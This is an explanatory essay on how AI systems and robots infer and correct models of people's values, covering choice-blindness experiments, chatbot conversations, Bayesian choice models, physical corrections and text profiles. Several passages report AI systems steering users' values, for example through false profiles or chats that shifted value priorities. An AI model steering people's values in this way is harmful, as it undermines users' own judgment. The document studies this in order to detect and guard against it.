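Chan and colleagues measured choices immediately after the assessment. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) followed people for a week. In two choice blindness experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people rated 12 political proposals from 0 to 100, including one to return control of Swedish schools from local councils to the state. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the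 opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm each answer, while the other half also had to explain it. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they left about half of the false ones uncorrected.

Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after a week. In the first experiment, when people had accepted a false answer, their new rating was on the opposite side from their original one 73% of the time after a few minutes and 41% of the time after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 67% and 47%. When people had corrected the false answer, the figure was never above 10%.

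Accepted and corrected answers aren't fully comparable, because people were less confident about the ones they accepted. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, accepted or not, with the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the false answers moved people's ratings by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 12.1 in the second. About 4.6 and 7.3 points remained a week later. That is a small shift on a 100-point scale, but it came from a few seconds of false information about a subject on which people supposedly hold firm views.

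When people accepted a false answer, those who had explained it moved about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. This result is less secure, because having to explain may also have affected which false answers people accepted. Across all altered answers, explaining made no clear difference (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085). The result among accepted answers is still a reason to be wary of a display that asks "Why is safety so important to you?" before the commuter has agreed that it is.

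She may also be unable to report the change afterwards. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, another choice blindness experiment, people later tried to remember their original answers. Their memory had moved towards the false answer in 68% of the cases where they had accepted one, while they misremembered only 19% of their unaltered answers.

The evidence is less clear on whether such changes spread to broader commitments. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that Swedish voters' intentions shifted after researchers altered their answers on several election issues and showed them a summary score that put them in the opposing camp. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports no change in voting intentions when a similar method was used in Argentina. Participants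 in that study were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". A ranking of one's values is arguably closer to a voting intention than to an opinion about school administration, so it may be harder to change.

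### Preferences that change on their own

Some preferences may be easy to change because people form them only when asked. Psychologists call these constructed preferences, and they depend partly on how the question is put. The commuter may never have considered how many extra minutes she would travel to avoid one blind bend. If the first number she sees is the system's, she may base her answer on it.

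People's answers can also change when they haven't been shown anything. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated the same six cases in every session. In the larger of two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people who had given at least half of those requested. People made their usual choice 99% of the time on the three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested ones, where some people chose each patient equally often. Only five of the 52 chose consistently on all six cases.

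Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They wavered more when the two patients scored similarly on the priorities the researchers had estimated for each person. That pattern fits a constructed preference, but it also fits a person with fairly steady weights who can't reliably judge close cases. The commuter's choice between A and B could be such a case.

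Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, on average. Some of the disagreement came from having only 60 choices per session, since models of a simulated decision-maker who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%. For comparison, models of two different people agreed on 73%. (The researchers built those models from all of each person's sessions, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable.)

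These results complicate any before-and-after test of a display. Someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, at random, will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time. If a developer asks people once, shows them a model and asks again, many will change their answers for reasons unrelated to the model. The developer needs a comparison group that answers twice without seeing the model in between.

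### Conversation and repeated use

Learning someone's values through conversation can change those values before there is a model to show the person. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice about three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a different third of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

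People who had chatted with an AI gave more weight to personal values, relative to social ones, than the readers did. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, depending on the model, and came mainly from higher scores for values such as achievement and power. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their values had shifted.

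The chats took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra thinking time may have contributed to the shift. Participants also didn't see a model of their own values. But a system that infers values from a conversation and asks for approval at the end would be asking when the shift was largest. The profile and the approval could then agree because the conversation had influenced both.

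Rahman and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a bot that was trying to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. How long an influence lasts may therefore depend on whether the system is arguing for something.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who talked with a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a survey for another, and no personal information for a third. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, think it more competent and be more willing to take its advice. They also became more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI. Most of these changes were about as large without personalisation as with it. Every group used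 a chatbot, so the passage of time and the repeated questions may partly explain the changes.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure people's value priorities, so their study can't show whether personalised systems change them. It does suggest that a person reviewing her profile on the thirtieth day may be more inclined to accept it than on the first, even if it is no more accurate. Memory did seem to affect disclosure. Judging by their messages, people whose chatbot drew on earlier conversations increased their personal disclosures faster than the others, although they didn't report disclosing more. A chatbot with memory would then have more to learn from, and its users might not realise how much they had told it.

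### Reflection or steering?

People can change their minds without anything having gone wrong. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes deliberation theory, an approach to public decisions in which small groups discuss competing arguments. Its supporters object to ranking policies by poll because polls don't account for how people learn and revise their opinions. The same objection could apply to a system that treated a person's first answer as final. Given how much answers varied in Boerstler and colleagues' study, there is no special reason to think the first one is the true one.

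Suppose the commuter's profile shows that she took the main road even on clear, dry days, and that this added fifteen minutes to each trip. She might conclude that safety matters more to her than she had thought. That would be reflection, because she has learned a fact about herself and can judge what it implies. If she changes her view just as much after reading only "our AI has found that you put safety first", the system has steered her. She can end up giving safety the same new weight and approving the model just as sincerely in both cases, so researchers need some way to tell reflection from steering.

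They could check whether the new view lasts. The shift Rahman and colleagues found would fail this test, since it had gone by the next task. But passing the test proves little, because some of Strandberg and colleagues' participants still held the reversed view a week later, even though it came from a false record. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to strengthen people's concern for others, that still had detectable effects after four weeks.

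In a stricter test, the researcher would give the commuter the best case for her earlier answer, including the downsides of the extra caution, and see whether she keeps the new one. Someone who has kept her old answer should hear arguments for the new one, or the test will favour whichever view goes unchallenged. The researcher could also tell the commuter that the assessment was random. She should then hold her new view less strongly if she adopted it because an AI seemed to know her, but not if she adopted it for good reasons. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the deception only after the final ratings, and Chan and colleagues only after the final choices, so neither experiment shows how much of the effect would have remained once participants knew.

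The most informative test is to show people different models and check whether their values change in the same way. Suppose a group of commuters starts with an average safety weight of 0.50. Researchers show a random half of them a profile with a weight of 0.7 and the other half a profile with a weight of 0.3. Afterwards, the first half averages 0.60 and the second 0.46. The overall average has risen to 0.53, so a rise of 0.03 is common to both halves. Each half is also 0.07 away from that average, in the direction of the profile it saw. That 0.07 is steering, because the researchers assigned the profiles at random.

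The 0.03 change common to all groups might come from reflection, prompted by thinking about safety, or from an outside influence on everyone. Rahman and colleagues' three chatbots came from different companies and moved people in much the same direction, so a change that appears with every model isn't necessarily the person's own. Asking people for their reasons and testing those reasons against contrary arguments would help distinguish reflection from outside influence.

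### Protecting the verdict

The simplest safeguard is to record the person's own answer before she sees the model. The commuter, for example, could make a few choices between routes, including A and B, and repeat the close ones on another day because her answers may waver. Chan and colleagues' first study is weak evidence that answering first makes people harder to sway, though it also differed from the later studies in other ways. Strandberg and colleagues' participants had all answered first, and many were swayed anyway. So the record may not prevent influence, but it lets a developer measure that influence without relying on the person's memory. She should also be able to see the record, clearly separated from anything the system inferred.

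When the system shows its model, it could also show one or two alternatives without saying which model is its own. Yun and colleagues hid the sources of their value charts in the same way. Chan and colleagues' third study suggests that hiding the source matters, because the same sentence had more influence when it seemed to come from experts. But the choice of alternatives can also steer people. If the commuter sees safety weights of 0.7 and 0.8, she may pick 0.7 as the moderate option. One alternative should therefore come from the answers she gave beforehand, and another should err in the opposite direction from the system's model.

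A delay would also help. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before an interaction, separately from it, or some time afterwards. Waiting until the next day might remove a shift like the one they found, though not one like the shift Strandberg and colleagues found. The system could then ask the person how sure she is as well as whether she agrees. Rieznik and colleagues' results suggest that a hesitant "yes" may signal an error she hasn't consciously noticed, but low confidence could equally mean that the choice is close.

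These findings suggest that planting errors in people's profiles is risky, because a false profile might change the values of someone who accepts it. A developer who uses this method should tell people afterwards which parts were false, show them their original answers, and check later whether any effect remains.

Sometimes the answers will still conflict. The commuter might choose A before seeing her profile, B immediately afterwards and A again a week later. The system shouldn't treat the second answer as a correction just because she explicitly approved it. It could keep both possibilities open, avoid sending her on long detours because of that one "yes", and ask her again on a morning when the choice between the two roads matters to her.

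## Correcting the model by accepting, rejecting or demonstrating

A system with two candidate models of the commuter needs a rule for how much each of her answers should affect which model it favours. The usual rule treats each choice as evidence, and gives it more weight the more reliably people choose what suits them. This lets her correct the system without making it switch models every time she wavers.

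### How one choice moves the model

The rule assumes that people usually pick the option that scores higher by their own weights, but slip more often when the scores are close. For a choice between routes A and B, the probability of picking A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the two routes' scores, e is about 2.718, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better route. If β is zero, she picks at random, and the larger it is, the more reliable her choice. Researchers call this a logistic or Boltzmann model of choice.

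Say the system thinks the commuter's true weights and the weights it learned are equally likely. It proposes B, and she picks A instead. A scores 0.06 more than B under her true weights and 0.08 less under the learned ones. With a sharpness of 10, the probability that she picks A is 0.65 if the true weights are right and 0.31 if the learned ones are. Bayes' rule combines these with the system's initial belief of 0.5 in each set of weights:

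P(true weights | she picks A) = (0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.31) ≈ 0.68

That is enough to change her route, because the system switches to A once its belief in her true weights passes about 0.57. But someone with her weights would still pick B 35% of the time, which would lower the system's belief to 0.34. On average, it would take around a dozen such answers to bring its belief to 0.95. A choice between C and D would be more informative, since she prefers D by a wider margin and is less likely to pick the wrong one by mistake. If she picked D, the system's belief would rise from 0.50 to 0.74.

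These numbers depend heavily on the sharpness, which reflects how careful the system assumes she was. Her choice of A raises the system's belief to only 0.54 with a sharpness of 2, but to 0.98 with a sharpness of 50. The system could roughly estimate her sharpness by repeating a few questions on different days, because a person who often changes her answer has a low sharpness.

The formula also compares two options, and a person who only says "no" to B has mentioned one. The system has to guess what she would have wanted instead:

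| What the system assumes she wanted instead of B | Belief in her true weights after "no" |
|---|---|
| A | 0.68 |
| D, which is fast and cheap but less safe | 0.80 |
| C, which is very safe but slow and expensive | 0.36 |

If the system assumes she wanted C, it treats her rejection as evidence for the weights she was trying to correct. A demonstration or a choice between two routes avoids this problem because it supplies the alternative.

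Saying nothing is even harder to interpret, because overriding a route takes effort. If that effort is as bad for the commuter as losing 0.10 on her own scale, she will usually let B stand, since it loses her only 0.06. When she does, a system that ignored the effort would lower the probability it assigns to her true weights from 0.50 to 0.34. A system that accounted for the effort would lower it only to 0.41, and would learn more from an override, which would raise it to 0.74.

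### Three scouts and a commander

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can teach a system by accepting and rejecting its proposals. In the study's computer game, one human commander and three robot scouts have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. Along the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The commander knows what percentage each goal counts for but can't tell the scouts, who start by assuming that each counts for 25%.

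In each round, every scout proposes a move and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts assume that she is more likely to accept a proposal if the team's plan is better with it than without it, so they treat a rejection as evidence that the plan is better without the proposal. They keep a single best estimate of the weights and adjust it after each round, rather than tracking the probability of every possible set of weights as in the commuter's example.

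The scouts also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. She can answer three proposals with eight combinations of "yes" and "no", and the scouts expect her to choose one that moves their estimate towards the truth. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, in which someone who says she likes warm coffee implies that she doesn't like it hot, since she would otherwise have said so.

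The scouts always propose the plan that looks best under their current estimate, even though they might learn more from other proposals. This lets the commander see where they have gone wrong. For example, if devices matter a lot and all three scouts walk past them, she can tell their estimate is off.

The analysis covered 135 psychology students, 45 in each of three groups, who gave feedback in about 16 rounds on average. The groups differed only in what accompanied the proposals. The researchers measured what the scouts had learned by comparing their ranking of the goals with the commander's, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

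| Group | What accompanied each proposal | Match between the scouts' ranking and the commander's |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | A description of the move | 0.2 |
| Brief explanation | Its main benefit, such as saving time | 0.4 |
| Full explanation | Its benefits and costs, and how the scouts' estimate of each goal's importance was changing | 0.5 |

The scouts' estimates settled a quarter of the way through the game but were still far from accurate. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means the scouts had put about 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and a tau of 0.2 means about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who saw only that the estimates had stopped changing might conclude that the scouts had finished learning.

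Either kind of explanation helped the scouts learn, with no detectable difference between the two. The full explanation did give commanders a more accurate picture of the scouts' estimate. That picture settled halfway through the game with full explanations and three-quarters of the way through with brief ones. With proposals alone, it never improved. (Explanations made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the scouts.)

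So commanders who better understood what the scouts had learned did not correct them measurably better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy playing the game to use the extra detail, or that with only eight possible replies, a commander can find the best one without understanding much. The second explanation would apply to any system that lets people answer only "yes" or "no". A commuter using such a system might see which weight is wrong but have no way to report it.

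Yuan and colleagues assigned each participant one of seven sets of percentages, most of them with a single dominant goal, and displayed it on the screen throughout the game. Participants could check a proposal against the displayed percentages, so the study tests whether people can convey a goal they already know, not whether they can recognise their own values.

### What people demonstrate when they know what is unclear

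A demonstration can give the system more information than a "yes" or a "no", but the system still has to work out which parts of it the person meant. In Merker and colleagues' experiment, the robot asked 12 people for new demonstrations of how to carry a mug. These improved the learned reward function only when the robot had named the feature it was unsure about.

Merker and colleagues extended the choice model by giving each feature its own sharpness. The probability of a demonstrated path x is then proportional to

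e^(β₁w₁φ₁(x) + β₂w₂φ₂(x) + … + βₙwₙφₙ(x))

where each w is a weight, each φ is a feature, and each β is how carefully the person was attending to that feature. Only the product of β and w affects the path, which is why demonstrations alone can't separate indifference from inattention. The robot tries to separate the two by asking her to attend to the laptop. It then assumes a high sharpness for the laptop in the new demonstrations and a low one for everything else, and makes the opposite assumption about the original demonstrations.

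This adjustment produced most of the benefit. Without it, demonstrations given after an explanation made the learned reward function slightly worse, by 0.017 on the normalised scale, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The sentence "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the algorithm information about what the person was thinking about.

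The demonstrations improved very little on the feature that the robot had named. When it named distance to a person, the average score on that feature was 0.418, compared with 0.412 with no guidance and 0.393 after people had watched the robot. People did pay less attention to everything else, as the instructions had encouraged them to. Some showed the robot a comfortable working distance and so moved closer to the object, while others kept as far away as they could. Both are sensible interpretations of the request, but they change the feature's weight in opposite directions.

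Naming the feature didn't make the task noticeably easier. Workload averaged 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 with no guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot, and the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked watching said it gave them a specific path to fix, but after watching, people often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn.

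As in the scout game, participants didn't have to consult their own values. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, and reminded them before each condition. At home, a user whose robot is uncertain about the laptop might not mind how close the mug comes to it, and a demonstration is a poor way to express that. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

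### Pushing the robot, and what it learns from the push

People can also correct a robot while it is moving. If a robot arm carries coffee too high above a table, the person next to it can push it down. Many robots give way to the push and then return to their original path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that the robot should treat the push as information about what the person wants. Their method works as follows:

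1. The robot plans the path that scores best under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, the robot bends the rest of that path in the direction of the push, as an estimate of the path she wanted.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths.
4. It changes the weights to favour her path, and plans the rest of the movement again.

The change to each weight is

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on her path − feature total on the robot's path)

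where α (alpha) controls the size of the step. Losey and colleagues derive this rule from a version of the choice model in which people want a high-scoring path but would rather not push hard. Because the robot updates its weights and not just its path, one push can affect what it does later. A person who pushes it closer to one table will find that it also moves closer to the next.

Losey and colleagues ran user studies in which a robot arm started with the wrong objective. They report that participants could teach it to do the task correctly by pushing it, and preferred robots that learned this way.

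The same rule would let the commuter correct her system by driving A when it proposes B. A is 0.3 lower than B on safety, 0.5 higher on speed and 0.3 higher on thrift. With α at 0.2, the weight on safety falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the weight on speed rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the weight on thrift rises from 0.10 to 0.16. A now scores slightly higher than B, and all three weights have moved towards her true ones.

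Her neighbour may want to change only the learned weight on speed, from 0.20 to 0.40. Like her, he prefers A to B, so he makes the same correction, and the system reduces the weight on safety and increases the weight on thrift, neither of which he wanted. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is common with robot arms, where someone who pushes a mug towards the table can easily tilt it as well.

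Their remedy is to assume that each correction is about one feature, in practice the one that changed most, and to adjust only that feature's weight. For the neighbour, that feature is speed. After one correction its weight is 0.30 and the system still proposes B, but after two it is 0.40, as he wants. For the commuter, the remedy makes things worse. The system would learn from her that speed counts for 0.40, which is too much, and it would never reduce the weight on safety.

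Both drivers choose A, so the system can't use that choice to tell them apart, and each rule works for only one of them. An earlier experiment by the same group found that changing one weight at a time reduced unintended learning, according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026). This suggests that people correcting robot arms more often resemble the neighbour, but people judging routes or summaries may not.

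### Changing the situation instead of the behaviour

Ngui and colleagues propose a correction that better separates the features a person might be objecting to. If someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and she could have intended any of these changes. In their method, the robot repeats exactly the same movement while she rearranges a virtual copy of the scene until the movement is acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, her objection must have been about the laptop.

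In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models trained on corrections to the robot's movement learned this. When the researchers made corrections by moving the laptop instead, one of the four models learned roughly the right rule. Two others became too cautious over a wide area, and the fourth failed to connect the change to the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether lay people would edit a scene as neatly. A study with users is planned.

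For the commuter, the equivalent would be to change route B's properties until she would accept it. She might drag a slider for B's speed and stop where B becomes as good as A. Under her true weights, that happens when B's speed rises from 0.4 to 0.6. B is then 0.3 better than A on safety and 0.3 worse on each of speed and thrift, so the two routes are equal only if safety counts for as much as speed and thrift together. Since the weights add up to one, the weight on safety must be 0.5.

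One edit would therefore reveal a number that the commuter's choice of A over B only narrows down. Ngui and colleagues make a similar point about edits that stop at the boundary of what is acceptable, though they haven't yet tested whether these edits can recover the weights. But the two options are closest at the boundary, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people waver most on close cases. The commuter might stop the slider at 0.6 today and 0.7 tomorrow. Her answers would still be useful if the system treated them as a range.

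### Intervening for reasons unrelated to values

The timing of a correction may also be informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that each moment of a robot's behaviour looks worse to a person than the last until she steps in, and that the corrected path is better than what the robot was about to do.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested these ideas on 876 corrections from a dataset in which 120 people supervised a robot arm placing coloured shapes in matching holes. People's actions after stepping in were especially useful for inferring which hole they had in mind. The moments beforehand were more useful for predicting when they would step in, with an average error of about one second. Both results held for people whose corrections were not in the model's training data. Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so Wang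 and Fitzgerald used these two tasks as proxies for learning them. But a model could predict interventions well by learning what makes people impatient rather than what they value.

There is some evidence that impatience and similar reactions affect when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people who supervised an exploring robot explained why they had taken over. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. Others reacted to walls and dead ends, or waited a set time for the robot to recover. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They also tended to step in when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A system that treated every correction as an improvement would have learned the wrong lesson from the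 rest.

People's standards also depend on what they expect. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the matching hole. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% for the rest. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it followed a script.

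When the arm moved directly towards its target, people with the better robot stepped in with 14% of its path left, on average, while people with the worse one waited until 5% was left. Everyone had the same goal, so the difference can't reflect what they valued. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. The researchers treated each correction as independent, although each person made many, so the result is less certain than its p-values imply.

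Wang and colleagues also report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the worse robot's failures and 2.8% of the better one's. These figures don't fit their other results. The worse robot failed 75% of the time, so if people had missed 11.3% of its failures, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures. The paper gives that share as 4.1%. The numbers would be consistent if the paper had swapped the labels of the two measures. People would then have missed 4.1% of the worse robot's failures and 7.1% of the better one's, which reverses the finding. Either way, people left some failures uncorrected, even though finding the right answer only required matching colours and they expected to earn more for each success.

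A commuter's system could run into the same problem as it improves. After a month of good routes, she may override it for a small fault that she would have ignored in the first week. If the system infers that her values have changed, it will alter weights that were right. It could allow for her changing tolerance by learning separately how readily she intervenes.

### When no set of weights explains the correction

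All these methods search for the best weights on the features the system already has. They can return an answer even if the person is reacting to something those features don't include.

Route B might end at an unlit car park, which the system cannot represent. The commuter picks A to avoid walking through the car park in the dark. In the system's data, she has given up a route with a higher safety score for a faster, cheaper one, so the probability it assigns to a safety weight of only 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Her cautious choice has lowered the system's estimate of how cautious she is. The system doesn't detect the error because one of its sets of weights explains her choice quite well.

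Other corrections point more clearly to a missing feature. Suppose route F scores 0.2 higher than route E on each of safety, speed and thrift, but ends at the unlit car park. F's overall score is then 0.2 higher for any positive weights that add up to one. With a sharpness of 10, the commuter should pick E only 12% of the time. If she picks it on three mornings out of three, the probability of that is about 0.0017 under any such weights, compared with 0.125 if she were choosing at random, so changing the weights won't help.

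A system can detect this by estimating the sharpness along with the weights. The estimated sharpness will be high if some set of weights explains a person's corrections, and will fall towards zero if none does, in which case the system treats the corrections as noise. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed a method of this kind for robots. According to Wang and Fitzgerald, it estimates how confident the robot can be that its current model explains a correction. When that confidence is low, the robot should learn little from the correction.

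This protects the weights, but it doesn't explain the correction. A low sharpness could mean a feature is missing or the person is careless. Consistency helps distinguish the two, since a careless commuter would sometimes pick F, while one who avoids the car park would pick E every time. The method also can't catch the error in the first car park example, where the wrong weights fit. That error might appear only on a journey that ends somewhere well lit, when the system offers her a road she finds too dangerous.

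Once the system detects that something is missing, the person can teach it a new feature. Ngui and colleagues build on a method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach it about laptops, she would start with the arm directly above one and draw it away. A neural network then learns a score that falls steadily along each of these movements. Ngui and colleagues' laptop-and-cup test shows that such a network can learn to respond to the wrong object, so the problem of assigning credit arises again when the system learns the new feature.

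The commuter could teach her system about lighting in the same way, by marking several walks that lead from dark places to bright ones. The system would then have to infer that she meant the lighting, not the distance from the car park. She might reasonably prefer to type "I don't like walking through an unlit car park".

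## Correcting the model in words

A system that stores its value model as text can use the commuter's sentence about the car park directly. The text may be a short profile, a list of rules, or a scoring rubric with weighted criteria. For each decision, the system gives a language model this text and the options, so editing one sentence can change the next decision without retraining the model.

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the numbers that recommender systems usually store about people with short written summaries that people could inspect and correct. The proposal also requires the system to personalise solely from the summary. If it also uses data that a person can't see, she may correct the summary and still get the same recommendations.

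### From a sentence to a different route

Suppose the commuter types "I don't like walking through an unlit car park." Before her route changes, the system has to:

1. turn her remark into an entry, such as "Avoids unlit car parks after dark"
2. store the entry and find it again when she next asks for a route
3. work out which routes it applies to
4. decide how much it counts against everything else

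Text makes it easy to add a missing feature. Route F scored 0.2 higher than route E on safety, speed and thrift. When the system used only those three features, no set of weights could explain why she chose E, but her sentence does.

Her sentence doesn't specify how much the car park matters, though. Suppose the system adds it to a rubric as a fourth criterion, on which E scores 1 and F scores 0. If the system gives this criterion a weight of 0.3 and shrinks the other weights in proportion, F's lead on the old criteria falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and E wins by 0.16. With a weight of 0.1, F still wins by 0.08. The decision changes only if the new weight is above about 0.17, and she never gave a number. A language model that reads a profile without any weights has to make the same trade-off, but she can't see how.

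Her correction could also go wrong earlier. If the system shortens the correction to "Avoids car parks", it will keep her out of F's car park at noon in June, when she would happily have used it. If the system has hundreds of entries and retrieves only those that resemble her request, "the quickest way to work" may not bring up an entry about lighting. And if the system has no data on which car parks are lit, it could find the entry but not be able to apply it.

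An edit can fail because the profile has a length limit. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) had a language model add new preferences to written profiles. The recommendations changed only after the researchers raised the profiles' length limit, because a profile needed more words to express a new preference. Someone who ran into such a limit would see no effect and might think she had worded her correction badly.

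### Entries that contradict each other

The commuter's list might already contain "Leave after half past eight, when the fog has cleared." She now adds "I take my son to school at eight on Tuesdays." The two entries share almost no words, but the system can't follow both on a foggy Tuesday.

*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this a semantic conflict. Finding one often takes several steps of reasoning, which common methods for searching stored text do badly. Resolving one conflict can create another. For example, if the system lets her leave earlier on Tuesdays, it weakens a rule she wrote for her own safety.

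Their interface highlights the entries that may conflict with a new one and proposes edits for the person to check. Twelve people used both it and ChatGPT Canvas, an editor in which a chatbot revises the text, to add information to two kinds of list, a game design document and a set of memories like those ChatGPT keeps. Although the interface could revise the whole list at once, half of them chose to see the conflicts first, without AI revisions, and then fixed them one at a time. The participants didn't report a significantly higher workload with the interface than with Canvas, but a study this small could easily miss a difference.

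The commuter's system could similarly show her that the school run affects her rule about fog before it rewrites either entry. If it resolves the conflict silently, her approval of one sentence will also change another without her knowledge.

### Turning answers into a weighted rubric

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) presents a way to get the weights from a conversation. One language model, the manager, asks a stakeholder a few clarifying questions before work begins. It turns the answers into a rubric and gives the rubric to a second model, the worker, which does the task. The rubric scores the work with a weighted sum, like the commuter's reward function, but its features are criteria written in words, such as "Includes citations to recent empirical studies". The manager writes new criteria for each task. A short program checks the simple ones, and a language model judges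 the rest.

A stakeholder could therefore read the rubric, delete a criterion or change a weight, and the worker would follow the new version without retraining. Masters and colleagues present this as an important advantage, but they didn't test it with people. A language model simulated the stakeholder, with preferences taken from reference rubrics that human experts had written for each task.

The tasks came from GDPVal, a benchmark of realistic office work that involves producing spreadsheets, documents and charts. Masters and colleagues trained the manager on 175 tasks and tested it on another 44. The worker attempted each task either once or eight times. When it made eight attempts, the system used the rubric to pick the best one. The table shows the results' scores on the experts' rubrics, where 1 is perfect.

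| Source of the rubric | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager trained on example conversations | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager also trained by reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The experts' own rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts, the best manager closed about 70% of the gap between having no rubric and having the experts' rubric. With one attempt it closed only a third, so the rubrics were more useful for choosing between finished pieces of work than for guiding the worker. The extra reinforcement learning helped on average (p = 0.018), but it improved the result on 22 tasks and worsened it on 19.

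It is less clear how much the stakeholder's answers contributed. Masters and colleagues also measured how closely each rubric's ranking of eight attempts matched the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best manager scored 0.87. A model that wrote a rubric from the task description, without a conversation, scored 0.80. Unlike the best manager, that model had no special training, so the difference could come from the training or the answers.

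A lay person may also find the questions harder than a simulated one does. Training penalized the manager for asking too much, and counted a hard question ten times as much as an easy one before putting the penalty on a logarithmic scale. But the simulated stakeholder decided which questions were hard. Masters and colleagues add that the manager could learn criteria that merely accompany good work, much as the patient's assistant could learn that she likes family doctors.

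### Asking people why they judged as they did

Real people answered the questions in a system that Blair, Larson and Law (2024) describe in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. Someone first names a value, such as respect, that she wants an AI agent to follow. The conversation then goes like this:

1. She watches a few clips of the agent, which the system has chosen to be as varied as possible, and explains in one to three sentences whether each is respectful.
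2. A language model guesses which features she is using and suggests others she could consider.
3. She says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter, and she can go back and revise her explanations.
4. The system shows her the new clip it is least sure about and asks her to explain that one too.

The agent in the clips picks apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, one per agent. If she keeps objecting when the agent enters a neighbour's orchard, the system might guess that her rule is to stay out of other agents' orchards. It might then ask whether she also cares about stealing apples or helping to clear up rubbish.

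To choose the clip in step 4, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

where the probabilities come from the language model. A clip it rates 0.9 respectful and 0.1 disrespectful has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one it rates 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so it would ask about the second. The conversation itself then serves as the value model. A language model reads all of it before judging any new clip.

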